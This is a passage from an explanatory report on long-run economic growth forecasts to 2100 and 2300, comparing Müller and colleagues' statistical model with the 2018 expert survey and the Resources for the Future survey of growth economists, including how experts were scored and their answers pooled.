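- 45 low- and middle-income countries, mainly in Africa and Latin America

There are also four pairs, including Austria with Germany, and Syria with Yemen, which had civil wars at the same time. Another 24 countries have no links. Most of these groupings make historical sense. Since the model used only growth data, this is some evidence that the relationships it found are real.

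These links add uncertainty to the world forecast because shared shocks do not cancel out across the 113 countries as independent ones largely would. But the remaining correlations are low enough that most of the country-level uncertainty still cancels. The 67 percent interval for world growth is only slightly wider than the interval for the global factor, and uncertainty about that factor accounts for about nine-tenths of the variance of the world forecast.

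### The forecasts

The model's central forecast is that world income per person will grow by 2.0 percent a year over the next century, with a 67 percent interval of 1.1 to 3.0 percent. Income per person after a hundred years would be a little over 7 times as high at the central rate, and 3 to 19 times as high across the interval. In the table, growth is in percent a year, and the intervals run from the 17th to the 84th percentile.

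| | 50 years: median | 50 years: 67% interval | 100 years: median | 100 years: 67% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global factor | 1.86 | 0.92 to 2.70 | 1.87 | 0.92 to 2.72 |
| World | 2.05 | 1.03 to 3.00 | 2.04 | 1.06 to 2.96 |
| OECD | 1.69 | 0.74 to 2.62 | 1.73 | 0.79 to 2.62 |
| Other countries | 2.13 | 1.05 to 3.11 | 2.10 | 1.11 to 3.04 |
| Early-growing Asian group | 1.47 | 0.17 to 2.67 | 1.62 | 0.53 to 2.64 |
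| 45 low- and middle-income countries | 2.43 | 1.37 to 3.45 | 2.38 | 1.38 to 3.28 |

The world figure is an average of countries' growth rates, weighted by their populations in 2017. Weighting by output would give the slower-growing rich countries more influence and slightly lower the figure.

If the distribution for the world were normal, its 67 percent interval would imply a 90 percent interval of about 0.4 to 3.6 percent. The actual 90 percent interval is probably a little wider because the distribution has fatter tails. Researchers later trimmed the most extreme parts of those tails when they adapted the model for climate policy. The model's interval for the world is almost the same as the 0.6 to 3.6 percent that the National Academies' far simpler example gave for the years to 2100.

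Catching up contributes little to world growth in this model because most countries converge so slowly. The world's median growth rate is less than 0.2 percentage points above the global factor's, and is much closer to Raftery and colleagues' 1.8 percent than to Startz's 2.6 percent.

China's position in 2017 was already close to μ_c, so the model predicts that China's growth will slow to about the same rate as the global factor. Singapore, the second-richest country in the data, grows by 1.4 percent a year in the central forecast. Liberia should recover quickly from its very low income, but the 90 percent interval for its income 50 years ahead includes outcomes in which it is still poorer than in the 1960s.

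For the United States, the 67 percent interval is 0.6 to 2.7 percent over 50 years and 0.7 to 2.6 percent over 100. Under the same normal approximation, the 90 percent interval over 100 years is roughly 0 to 3.3 percent. Müller and Watson's single-series method, with US data from 1901, gave 0.7 to 3.3 percent over 75 years. The newer model's interval extends lower, probably because its prior requires underlying growth to drift, whereas the earlier method gave substantial weight to a fixed mean.

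Intervals for individual countries are generally narrower at 100 years than at 50. The average width of the 67 percent interval falls from 2.7 percentage points to 2.2. Müller and colleagues explain that short-lived shocks average out over the longer period, and that this effect outweighs the extra time underlying growth has to drift. The 90 percent intervals are typically 5 percentage points wide at 50 years.

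For the global factor these effects almost cancel, so its interval is about as wide at 100 years as at 50. Most of the narrowing must therefore come from the country terms. A country's relative income tends to return to its long-run position, so a movement that is large over 50 years adds less to its average growth rate when spread over 100. For the typical country in the model, the country terms' contribution to the uncertainty falls from about 1.3 points a year at 50 years to about 0.8 at 100.

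Pooling the countries also rules out some implausible futures. Müller and colleagues made a second set of forecasts using only each country's own data. The intervals were usually much wider. In these forecasts, the Central African Republic kept shrinking, and South Korea grew so fast that its median forecast income after a century was more than six times that of the United States. For countries such as Denmark and Ecuador, the other countries' data made little difference.

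### Sensitivity to the assumptions

Müller and colleagues tested how much the forecasts depend on the prior for σ_m by shifting it down and up by half. They also changed the cutoff between slow and fast movements and fitted the model only to data from 1950 onwards. The table gives the results for average world growth over 100 years. The last column again assumes a normal distribution.

| Version | Median σ_m after fitting | Median growth | 67% interval | Approximate 90% interval |
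|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.13 | 2.04 | 1.06 to 2.96 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Prior for σ_m halved | 0.56 | 2.17 | 1.45 to 2.87 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Prior for σ_m raised by half | 1.69 | 1.95 | 0.69 to 3.11 | −0.1 to 4.0 |
| Only movements longer than 26 years | 1.29 | 1.92 | 0.85 to 2.91 | 0.2 to 3.7 |
| Movements longer than 10 years | 1.05 | 2.04 | 1.09 to 3.01 | 0.4 to 3.7 |
| Data from 1950 only | 1.37 | 2.05 | 1.03 to 3.02 | 0.4 to 3.7 |

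The posterior for σ_m moves almost one for one with its prior, and the forecast changes with it. With the lower prior, the approximate 90 percent interval runs from people being 2.7 times as rich after a century to 28 times as rich. With the higher prior, it runs from a tenth poorer than today to 50 times as rich. The data give almost no grounds for choosing between the two forecasts.

Raising the prior widens the interval mainly on the lower side, lowering the 17th percentile by 0.37 points but raising the 84th by only 0.15. This is because growth in the OECD slowed over the last 25 years of the sample. If underlying growth can move a lot, the model treats more of this slowdown as persistent and starts the forecast from a lower rate, which offsets part of the widening on the upper side.

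The other three tests barely change the forecast, which is good evidence that the choice of cutoff and starting year matters little. They are weaker evidence about whether the interval has the right width, because all three use the baseline prior for σ_m. The working paper reports no comparable test for the range of half-lives.

### Trial forecasts from 1977, 1987 and 1997

Müller and colleagues also fitted the model to data up to 1977, 1987 and 1997 and compared its forecasts with what happened next. For each country, they found the outcome's percentile in the forecast distribution. If the forecasts were well calibrated, about a quarter of the outcomes should fall in each quarter of the distribution. The comparison uses the country terms, so it tests forecasts of how countries moved relative to the rich world's average.

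| Forecast made in | Years ahead | Lowest quarter | Second | Third | Highest quarter | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 20 | 57% | 14% | 18% | 11% | 0.01 |
| 1977 | 30 | 50% | 15% | 19% | 16% | 0.06 |
| 1977 | 40 | 46% | 17% | 17% | 20% | 0.14 |
| 1987 | 20 | 30% | 31% | 22% | 17% | 0.42 |
| 1987 | 30 | 27% | 26% | 28% | 19% | 0.83 |
| 1997 | 20 | 12% | 29% | 29% | 29% | 0.47 |

The forecasts from 1977 were too optimistic. About half of the countries ended up in the lowest quarter of their distributions, doing much worse relative to the rich countries than predicted. The later forecasts did considerably better.

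The p-value is the chance of a mismatch at least this large if the model is correct. If the 113 countries were independent, finding 46 percent of them in the lowest quarter would be extremely unlikely. But the calculation allows for the fact that countries tend to do badly together, so one bad period for a large group is much weaker evidence against the model than dozens of separate failures. Even so, a user of the model in 1977 would have overestimated many countries' growth over the next 20 years, and the p-value of 0.01 suggests that this was more than bad luck.

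Each forecast of the global factor has only one outcome. The outcomes for the three forecasts from 1977 fell at the 41st, 38th and 30th percentiles, those for the two from 1987 at the 30th and 20th, and that for the one from 1997 at the 24th. Growth was below the median forecast each time but never close to the edge of the distribution. Müller and colleagues conclude only that these results give no evidence against the forecasts.

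All six outcomes come from the same 40 years, which contain just two separate 20-year periods. Much narrower or wider intervals would not have clearly failed the test either. If the intervals had been half as wide around the same medians, the outcomes would have fallen between about the 5th and 32nd percentiles, and if they had been twice as wide, between about the 34th and 45th. The prior for σ_m also reflects growth rates up to 2017, so if the trials used the same prior, they gave the model some information unavailable to a forecaster in 1977.

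Tests on more variables do not use horizons much closer to a century. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* compares six forecasting models, including some based on Müller and Watson's method, on ten economic variables with long records in many countries. One of the models based on that method, which does not require the forecaster to know how persistent a variable is, gave reasonably accurate probabilities at horizons of 10 and 25 years for variables that tend to return to a stable mean.

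## The 2018 survey of economists on growth to 2100

Unlike a statistical model, an economist can consider developments that have no precedent in the historical data. In *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) asked economists for percentiles of average growth to 2100, and also applied Müller and Watson's low-frequency statistical method to world GDP per capita since 1900.

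The 2018 survey had few earlier surveys to build on. Christensen (2013), in *Expert Elicitation of Long Run Economic Growth*, found only one that asked about uncertainty, an unpublished survey that Nordhaus sent to seven economists in 1995. Their average estimates of annual growth were 1.3 percent for the lower quartile, 2.2 percent for the median and 3.1 percent for the upper quartile. Webster and colleagues questioned five more experts in 2002, all from one institution.

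### The experts and the questions

Leading economists nominated the experts. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, lists the criteria: contributions to research on growth, familiarity with empirical work on the medium and long run, and a spread of regional knowledge. The researchers then chose those with the most nominations.

Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues published preliminary results in *Modeling Uncertainty in Climate Change* (2015). Starting in the summer of 2014, they sent the survey to 25 economists, 11 of whom had completed it by June 2015. The final study used forecasts from 16 economists, according to ScienceBlog's *We may be underestimating future economic growth, and its potential climate effects*.

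In the online survey, the experts forecast average growth in GDP per capita for 2010 to 2050 and 2010 to 2100, giving their 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles for each period.

The questions covered the world, the United States, China, and high-, middle- and low-income countries. The 2013 design defined high-income countries as those with more than $30,000 per person a year and low-income countries as those with less than $2,000. Past growth was a poor guide for the low-income group. The project had figures for only three low-income countries in 1900–1925 and six in 1925–1950. The group's average growth rose from 0.2 percent a year in 1925–1950 to 3.8 percent in 1975–2000, while the high-income group's rose only from 1.6 to 2.2 percent.

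The survey also included questions about how much good and bad shocks might change growth, what growth would be in the following year, and why the experts had answered as they did. It included a warning that people tend to be overconfident, and practice questions, one of them about recent US growth, gave the experts a chance to notice this in themselves.

The experts could look at charts of world growth from 1900 to 2000, drawn from a database by Robert Barro and José Ursúa and another by Angus Maddison. The statistical forecast used much the same history. So if both methods put average growth near 2 percent, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent sources would be.

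The experts rated their own expertise from 1 to 10, where 5 meant they had studied the subject without specialising in it and 10 meant they were among the leading experts. The average was 5.99. Christensen and his co-authors took this as a sign that the respondents were not very confident in their ability to forecast growth over such a long period. The respondents were prominent growth economists, but few economists work on forecasts for 2100.

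### Fitting and pooling the answers

The researchers fitted a normal distribution to each expert's five percentiles, choosing the mean and standard deviation that came closest to the answers. The Modeling Uncertainty Project's *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2015) gives the results for the first 11 respondents. The table lists these results from the lowest mean to the highest, in percent a year for 2010 to 2100. The last column is calculated from the fitted curves.

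| Expert | Mean | Standard deviation | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 2.16 | −2.2 to 3.4 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 0.77 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| 7 | 1.98 | 0.48 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| 6 | 2.18 | 2.09 | −0.5 to 4.9 |
| 8 | 2.26 | 1.78 | 0.0 to 4.5 |
| 4 | 2.34 | 0.17 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 11 | 2.40 | 1.54 | 0.4 to 4.4 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.77 | 1.5 to 3.5 |
| 3 | 2.58 | 0.77 | 1.6 to 3.6 |
| 10 | 2.70 | 1.16 | 1.2 to 4.2 |
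| 9 | 4.30 | 1.16 | 2.8 to 5.8 |

Nine of the 11 means lie between 1.5 and 2.7 percent. The experts disagreed far more about how uncertain growth is, with the largest standard deviation almost 13 times the smallest.

Gillingham and colleagues judged that a normal curve fitted most of the experts well. They also ran a formal test of the fit, but the test's results match a comparison with a normal curve of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which was not the curve fitted to any expert, so the test is not evidence for or against the fit. Even a perfect fit to five percentiles would only support the curve between the 10th and the 90th. The probabilities outside that range come from the researchers' choice of a normal curve.

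The researchers pooled the answers by averaging the experts' 10th percentiles, then their 25th percentiles, and so on, and fitting a normal curve to the five averages. For the first 11 experts, this gave a mean of 2.29 percent and a standard deviation of 1.15 percentage points. The final study used trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme answers.

With this method, an expert's own uncertainty widens the pooled distribution, but disagreement between experts does not. Suppose one expert is certain that growth will be 1 percent and another is certain that it will be 3 percent. Their forecasts average to 2 percent at every percentile, so the pooled forecast puts all its probability on a value that both experts rule out.

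A forecaster can instead average the probabilities, which in this example gives even odds of 1 and 3 percent. The variance of the pooled distribution is then the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means:

pooled variance = average of σ_i² + variance of μ_i

For the 11 experts in the table, the first term is 1.75 and the second is 0.72, which gives a standard deviation of 1.57 points instead of 1.15. The difference is greatest in the tails.

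| | Averaging percentiles | Averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.15 points | 1.57 points |
| Chance that average growth is below zero | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| Chance that average growth is above 5% | 0.9% | 4.7% |

More than half of the 4.7 percent comes from Expert 9 alone. Gillingham and colleagues reported that their results hardly depended on the pooling method, but every method they compared averaged either the experts' percentiles or the means and standard deviations of their fitted curves, so the comparison would not have revealed this difference.

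Averaging percentiles makes sense if the experts have much the same information and differ mainly because of random errors in judgment, because it removes some of the error. But some may differ because they have different theories of growth, and nobody knows which theory will hold through 2100. In that case the disagreement is part of the uncertainty, and averaging percentiles leaves it out. The choice barely affects the central forecast, but averaging probabilities is probably better for estimating the tails.

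### The forecasts

In the final survey, the pooled mean for world growth from 2010 to 2100 was 2.06 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.12 points. The 10th percentile was 0.60 percent and the 90th was 3.47 percent.

The mean had fallen by almost a quarter of a percentage point since the preliminary results. Trimming does not explain the drop, because the trimmed mean for the first 11 experts was 2.30 percent. If those 11 kept their answers, the later five must have expected only about 1.5 percent on average. With a panel this small, a few more replies can noticeably change the central forecast.

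The statistical method gave a similar central estimate to the experts' but a narrower range. The middle half of its distribution ran from 1.7 to 2.7 percent a year, compared with 1.4 to 2.9 percent for the experts. If both distributions are roughly normal, the standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points for the statistical method and 1.1 for the experts.

The project's own data allow a rough check on the narrower figure. In the twentieth century, the growth rates of successive 25-year periods had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points, depending on the source. If such periods were independent, average growth over 90 years would have a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.7 points. The experts' wider range therefore makes sense only if they expected long-lasting changes in growth, or changes larger than those of the past century.

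Müller and colleagues' model, which lets underlying growth drift, later gave an approximate 90 percent interval of 0.4 to 3.6 percent. That is nearly as wide as the interval from the experts' normal curve, 0.2 to 3.9 percent.

Gillingham and colleagues also compared the survey with growth over the past thousand years, but the comparison is probably a poor guide to how wide a forecast of GDP per capita should be. They calculated that growth rates for the ten centuries from 1000 to 2000 had a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a maximum of 3.7 percent, which would suggest that the experts were slightly too certain. The 3.7 percent probably refers to total output, which includes population growth, because the project's own figures for the twentieth century average only about 2.2 percent per person.

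### Climate scenarios and the highest emissions path

Christensen and colleagues concluded that growth is much more uncertain than studies of climate change usually assume. For example, in one version of the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, world GDP per capita grows by between 1.0 and 2.8 percent a year from 2010 to 2100. The experts' normal curve puts about 17 percent of the probability below that range and 25 percent above it. An analyst who treats that range as the limits of what could happen therefore leaves out about two-fifths of the experts' distribution.

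Christensen and colleagues also pointed to consequences for US social insurance programmes, but their result on emissions attracted the most attention. They estimated a greater than 35 percent chance that greenhouse gas concentrations will exceed those in RCP 8.5, the most severe of the standard paths that climate scientists use.

Economic growth has a large effect on the results of models that link the economy to the climate. Christensen reported in 2013 that in DICE, one of these models, raising productivity growth by two standard deviations increased carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 by 163 percent. Gillingham and colleagues tested six such models by doubling the uncertainty about one input at a time. Doubling the uncertainty about growth increased the standard deviation of warming in 2100 by 62 percent. The increase was 40 percent for the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide and 6 percent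 for population.

But the chance of exceeding an emissions path also depends on how much carbon dioxide the economy emits per dollar of output, so it can't be calculated from a growth forecast alone. Emissions per dollar could fall quickly if clean energy becomes cheap or governments restrict emissions. In Raftery and colleagues' model, growth accounts for only half of the uncertainty about emissions in 2100, and emissions per dollar account for nearly all the rest.

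Christensen linked faster growth to higher emissions "in the absence of meaningful climate policy" in a University of Illinois press release, *Uncertainty in long-run economic growth likely points toward greater emissions* (2018). The 35 percent is therefore best read as a warning about a world that does little to cut emissions, and it is too high as a forecast if countries do cut them.

Fossil fuels are also finite. When Gillingham and colleagues ran DICE at very high growth rates, carbon fuels began to run out, and further growth added little to emissions. This lowers the most extreme concentrations. It probably has less effect on the 35 percent, because supply became a constraint only when growth was more than about two standard deviations above the model's baseline, which has a probability of just a few percent.

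Burgess, Langendorf and colleagues later questioned the growth forecast itself. In *Long-standing historical dynamics suggest a slow-growth, high-inequality economic future*, they argue that the historical relationship between income and growth points to a much poorer world in 2100 than many forecasts allow for. They project income per person at less than a quarter of its level in the fastest-growing Shared Socioeconomic Pathway. Emissions would then be well below those in the highest-emissions path, even if the economy relied on fossil fuels as much as that pathway assumes.

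The experts allowed for such slow growth but gave it a much lower probability. The argument extends a curve beyond the incomes in the data, so it gives a reason to doubt the 35 percent but does not establish a better number.

### Overconfidence

When people give a range they are 80 percent sure of, the true answer usually falls outside it much more than 20 percent of the time. Davidson notes that people also tend to start from a single best guess and adjust too little for uncertainty, and that warnings and practice questions rarely fix either problem. Both problems are worst for highly uncertain quantities, such as growth over ninety years.

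Some of the individual answers look overconfident. Expert 4 was 80 percent sure that growth would average between 2.1 and 2.6 percent, and Expert 9 was 80 percent sure that it would average between 2.8 and 5.8 percent. These ranges do not overlap, so average growth will fall outside at least one of them.

Expert 4's standard deviation of 0.17 points is hard to defend for another reason. World growth varied by 2.9 points from year to year after 1900. Even if the underlying rate were known exactly, independent yearly shocks of that size would give a standard deviation of 0.3 points in average growth over ninety years. The expert's range is plausible only if growth stays as steady as it was in the last quarter of the twentieth century, when it varied by 1.1 points a year.

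Suppose the economists were overconfident, and the pooled forecast's 80 percent range, from 0.60 to 3.47 percent, really has only a 60 percent chance of containing the outcome. Assuming a normal distribution, the true 80 percent range would be about 50 percent wider, from roughly −0.1 to 4.2 percent. The 60 percent is only an illustration, because these economists have no track record of forecasts over such a long horizon and won't have one in time to be useful.

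The survey is better evidence about the middle of the distribution than about its edges. A group of well-regarded growth economists, surveyed in the mid-2010s, expected average growth near 2 percent and thought that 1 or 3 percent would be unsurprising. The questions did not cover growth in any single year or decade after 2050, and they did not prompt the experts to think about advanced AI or the acceleration of growth before 1900. They also did not cover any outcome that an expert considered less than 10 percent likely, so two economists could have given the same five percentiles even if one saw a 5 percent chance of a radical break in growth and the other saw none.

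## The Resources for the Future survey of growth economists

Resources for the Future asked growth economists for the 1st and 99th percentiles of their forecasts, whereas the 2018 survey had stopped at the 10th and 90th. It asked for forecasts as far ahead as 2300, tested how well each economist judged uncertainty, and gave more weight to those who did well.

### The interviews

Rennert and colleagues interviewed ten economists recommended by their peers: Robert Gordon, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daron Acemoglu, Chad Jones, Melissa Dell, Lant Pritchett, Jean Chateau, Pietro Peretto, Mun Ho and Dominique van der Mensbrugghe. These economists disagree about how much technology will add to growth. Gordon has long argued that recent inventions will do less for growth than electricity and the car did, while Brynjolfsson expects large gains from digital technology.

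The researchers interviewed each economist separately by video for about two hours in 2019 or 2020. Rennert and colleagues published the economists' names but not who gave which answers. They had planned for about 15 participants. In their experience, a panel needs at least six people, and adding more than 20 improves the result little.

The interview began with four practice questions on subjects such as Saudi Arabia's past growth, and the economists learned the answers afterwards. They then answered 11 calibration questions without looking anything up, and the researchers scored their responses against the known answers.

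Finally, the economists gave their 1st, 5th, 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles for GDP per capita in the OECD in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. The researchers did not ask about individual countries because nobody could give percentiles for more than a hundred countries and the links between them in two hours. They planned to use Müller and colleagues' model to estimate GDP per capita in the other countries.

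The economists forecast income levels, and those who preferred to think in growth rates could convert them to levels with a spreadsheet. The researchers urged the economists to pay attention to the levels, which show what a growth rate means over such a long period. Between 2020 and 2300, growth of 2 percent a year would make people about 256 times as rich, and growth of 3 percent would make them almost 4,000 times as rich.

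The researchers turned each economist's five percentiles into a full distribution by fitting a Johnson SU curve to the logarithm of income. Unlike the normal curve in the 2018 survey, this curve can be lopsided and have fat tails. They then averaged the economists' probabilities instead of their percentiles, so disagreement between the economists widened the combined distribution.

### How the Classical Model scores experts

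The scoring method is called the Classical Model. Roger Cooke, one of Rennert's co-authors, developed it by analogy with classical hypothesis testing. The hypothesis is that an expert's percentiles are accurate, so that 5 percent of true values fall below the expert's 5th percentile, 45 percent between the 5th and the 50th, and so on. The 11 calibration questions asked for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the following quantities:

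- average GDP growth from 1980 to 2017 in China, South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa
- how much growth varied from year to year in the same three places
- the average error of the US Congressional Budget Office's five-year growth forecasts
- the cost of starting a business in 2018, relative to income per person, in low-income and in high-income countries
- the number of days it took to enforce a contract in 2018 in the same two groups of countries

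An expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers to a question into four parts, with probabilities of 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent. The researchers count how many of the 11 true values fall in each part and measure the mismatch:

D = 2N · Σ s_i · ln(s_i / p_i)

N is the number of questions, s_i is the share of true values that fall in part i, and p_i is the probability the expert gave to that part. The score for statistical accuracy is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a D at least this large. It is calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, and a score near 0 is bad. With 11 questions, the highest possible score is 0.85, because 5 percent of 11 is not a whole number.

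An expert could score well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so the method also rewards narrow ones. The informativeness score compares the expert's distribution with one that spreads probability evenly over an interval containing all the experts' percentiles and the true value. Suppose this interval runs from 0 to 10 percent. An expert with percentiles of 2, 4 and 6 percent scores 0.56, and one with percentiles of 3, 4 and 5 percent, a range half as wide, scores 1.15.

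The researchers multiply each expert's two scores and weight the experts in proportion to the product, but they give no weight to experts with an accuracy score below 0.05. Nine of the ten economists have scores, because one opted out of the calibration questions. The numbers of misses in the table are calculated from the accuracy scores and the formula for D. For two experts, two different numbers of misses would give the same score.

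| Expert | True values outside the 90% range, of 11 | Accuracy | Informativeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.706 | 0.673 | 30% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.399 | 0.829 | 21% |
| 3 | 3 or 5 | 0.008 | 0.894 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.197 | 0.659 | 8% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.215 | 1.094 | 15% |
| 6 | 3 | 0.327 | 1.131 | 23% |
| 7 | 1 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 3% |
| 8 | 5 | 0.018 | 1.087 | 0 |
| 9 | 5 or 7 | 0.0003 | 0.727 | 0 |

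Expert 1 was nearly perfect, with one of the eleven true values outside the 90 percent range and the other ten split evenly above and below the medians. The product of 0.706 and 0.673 is 0.475, which is 30 percent of the total for the six experts who passed.

Expert 6 gave the narrowest ranges and missed three true values, when a well-calibrated expert would miss about one. Expert 6's accuracy score was less than half of Expert 1's, but high informativeness made up for much of this, and Expert 6 received a weight of 23 percent. Expert 8 gave ranges almost as narrow but missed five true values, and so failed the test and received no weight.

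The theory requires a cut-off but does not determine its value. The cut-off that gave the combined forecast the best score would have put all the weight on Expert 1. The researchers rejected it because the result would have depended on a single person, and instead used 0.05, the conventional threshold in hypothesis testing. This cut-off makes little difference, because without any cut-off the three rejected experts would have shared less than 2 percent of the weight.

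### Does the score measure skill at forecasting 2100?

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the method has to use questions with known answers to test whether people know the limits of their knowledge. An economist who has forgotten how fast China grew can still do well by giving a suitably wide range. The questions about the variability of growth and the budget office's errors are the most similar to long-run forecasting, since they concern how hard growth is to predict.

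The remaining questions are less relevant. An economist who has a good sense of how uncertain they are about the cost of starting a business in 2018, a measured fact they may half remember, may still misjudge how far growth could depart from everything in the record. None of the questions covers a period longer than 38 years or tests whether someone can recognise when the past has stopped being a good guide.

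The calibration questions also stopped at the 5th and 95th percentiles, so the scores provide no direct evidence about the 1st and 99th. Testing those would take hundreds of questions, because only one true value in fifty would fall outside a well-calibrated expert's 1st-to-99th percentile range.

Eleven questions are too few to test even the 5th and 95th percentiles. An expert whose 5th-to-95th percentile ranges missed four of the true values, two on each side, could still pass with a score of 0.13. Expert 4's ranges missed none, but eight of the true values fell on the same side of the expert's medians. If three of those eight had fallen on the other side, the expert's score would have risen from 0.197 to 0.492 and the expert's weight would have more than doubled. The formula also treats the questions as independent, but someone who misjudges how long it takes to enforce a contract in poor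 countries will probably misjudge it in rich ones too.

Rennert and colleagues note that a perfectly calibrated expert's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the difference between 0.4 and 0.5 is unimportant. Yet the weights are proportional to these scores. Experts 1 and 4 were almost equally informative, but Expert 1 got more than three times the weight, and the difference in weight could easily be luck.

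The researchers tested whether luck could explain the differences in accuracy between the nine experts by randomly shuffling their answers among them 1,000 times. Shuffling removes the effect of individual skill, so if some experts were better calibrated than others, the real panel's best and worst accuracy scores should be more extreme than those of nearly all the shuffled panels. The real panel's best score was higher than the best in only 36 percent of the shuffled panels, and its worst score was lower than the worst in 91 percent, short of the usual 95 percent threshold.

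Informativeness did pass this test, because experts who gave narrow ranges on one question tended to give them on others. The researchers concluded that the differences in performance were not due to chance, but their figures support this only for informativeness and not for accuracy, which affects the weights more.

The best defence of the method comes from cross-validation. Researchers take the calibration questions from an earlier panel, compute the weights from some of them, and score the weighted forecast on the rest. According to Rennert and colleagues, performance-weighted forecasts have been more accurate and informative than equally weighted ones in such tests. Cooke co-wrote the main study they cite. The tests show that skill on some calibration questions carries over to others of the same kind, but they can't show that it carries over to forecasting growth in 2100.

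Scoring experts at all is easier to defend, because averaging everyone equally gives badly calibrated experts as much influence as good ones. In 49 earlier studies with 530 experts, about three-quarters failed the calibration test at the 0.05 level, so overconfidence is common even among specialists. In this survey six of the nine experts passed, so the choice of weights matters less than usual.

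The researchers also scored the two combined forecasts as if each were an expert. Performance weighting raised accuracy only from 0.37 to 0.49, while informativeness rose from 0.27 to 0.46. In the example with an interval from 0 to 10 percent, that difference in informativeness means one range is about 30 percent wider than the other. So the weights mainly narrowed the ranges. Since the evidence that they identify the better forecasters is weak, equal weights are probably safer for anyone interested in the tails.

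### The forecasts

Most of the economists' median forecasts were for slower growth than in the past hundred years. With either set of weights, the combined forecasts had lower medians and narrower ranges than Müller and colleagues' model for all four dates. Equal weighting gave a higher median than weighting by score, so the experts with better scores tended to expect slower growth. This difference almost disappeared in the forecasts for 2300.

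The economists' combined forecast for 2100 had a lower median and a narrower range than the model's, so the model's figures put rough upper limits on both. Over both 50 and 100 years, the model's median for the OECD is about 1.7 percent a year, and its 90 percent interval is roughly 0.2 to 3.3 percent if the distribution is close to normal. The economists' median was therefore below about 1.7 percent, which would make people in the OECD less than four times as rich in 2100 as in 2020. Their 90 percent range was less than about three percentage points wide.

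For average growth through 2300, the combined 1st percentile was −0.6 percent a year and the 99th was 4.4 percent. Average income in 2300 would be less than a fifth of its 2020 level at the lower rate and about 170,000 times that level at the higher rate. According to Rennert and colleagues, long-run growth above 4 percent or around zero is highly unlikely but possible under both the economists' forecasts and the statistical model.

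In a published comment on the study, the economist Reguant (2021) objected that the experts had to forecast a process nobody has ever observed. Reguant accepted that every other method has the same problem and considered the survey an improvement on scenarios. The objection applies most strongly to the forecasts for 2200 and 2300. A distribution that extends 280 years ahead can record what ten economists believed, but their experience and the calibration questions give little reason to trust its exact width.

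### The reasons they gave

The researchers asked the economists what would have to happen for growth to be very high or very low. They offered a list of possible causes, to which the economists could add their own. Rapid technological progress was the most common explanation for high growth, followed by regional cooperation and advances in medicine. Climate change was the most common explanation for low growth, followed by world conflict, natural catastrophes and global health crises.

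Some of the widest ranges came from economists who explicitly included events that are absent from, or only partly present in, the historical record. The survey's main advantage over the statistical models is that economists can account for such events. But "rapid technological progress" could mean AI that does most human work or a somewhat better version of the past century, so these categories do not show how much probability anyone gave to AI in particular.

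Analysts planned to use the growth forecasts to calculate climate damages, so the forecasts had to leave those damages out. Kevin Rennert explained in the study's published *General Discussion* (2021) that including them would count the same losses twice. The researchers therefore asked the economists to revise their percentiles for a world without further climate damage or climate policy.

Only two of the ten did so, and the changes were generally small. Several others said climate change was a major reason for their low forecasts, but that they could not separate it from everything else they had considered. The lower tail therefore probably still includes some climate damage. Low-growth futures contribute heavily to the social cost of carbon, so even a small amount of double counting there could raise the estimate.

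Many of the economists also expected breakthroughs in clean energy to cut emissions dramatically, which suggests that faster growth would be accompanied by lower emissions. Reguant pointed out that the project's separate panel on emissions seemed to expect the opposite, at least until 2050. Each panel answered only its own questions, so neither had to reconcile its view with the other's.

### The excluded expert

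One economist's percentiles allowed for events that would end civilisation. Rennert and colleagues left these answers out of the final results. They said that such events were outside the survey's scope and incompatible with the assumptions behind US policy analysis, and that the answers pulled the combined distributions unreasonably far towards extreme values.

A single expert can have this effect because the combined distribution averages the experts' probabilities. If one of ten equally weighted experts sees a 10 percent chance that civilisation will end before 2300, the average is 1 percent even if the other nine consider it impossible. The 1st percentile then falls at the boundary of total collapse, while the median barely moves.

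The upper tail is just as sensitive. Under the performance weights, Expert 1 alone could determine the 99th percentile, because any outcome that this expert gives a 3.3 percent chance has at least a 1 percent chance overall.

The exclusion makes sense in a study of the social cost of carbon, because rules on power plants and cars make little difference to a civilisation that is about to end for other reasons. If collapse were included, even a small chance of extreme poverty could outweigh all the ordinary futures in the calculation. In one of the researchers' versions of the Ramsey formula, η is 1.24, so a dollar counts about 300 times as much to someone with a hundredth of today's income.

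Because of this exclusion, the panel's 1st percentile of −0.6 percent applies only if civilisation survives. An estimate of the overall risk would also have to include the chance of collapse, for which the survey gives no figure.

The published account also does not make clear whether the excluded economist is the one who opted out of the calibration questions. If they are different people, the excluded economist is one of the nine in the table, and the weights used may differ from those shown.

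## How the survey and the model were merged, and what happened to the tails

The ten economists had forecast income only for the OECD as a whole and only for four dates, but calculating climate damages requires yearly incomes for every country. Rennert and colleagues therefore used the survey to adjust the growth paths from Müller and colleagues' model. They combined the adjusted paths with projections of population and emissions to 2300 and called the result the Resources for the Future Socioeconomic Projections, or RFF-SPs.

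### Reweighting the simulated paths

The model generated 2,000 simulated futures from 2018 to 2300, each with a path for the global factor and a path for each of the 113 countries relative to it. In the original model, all the futures are equally likely. Rennert and colleagues changed these probabilities until growth in the OECD matched a set of target percentiles.

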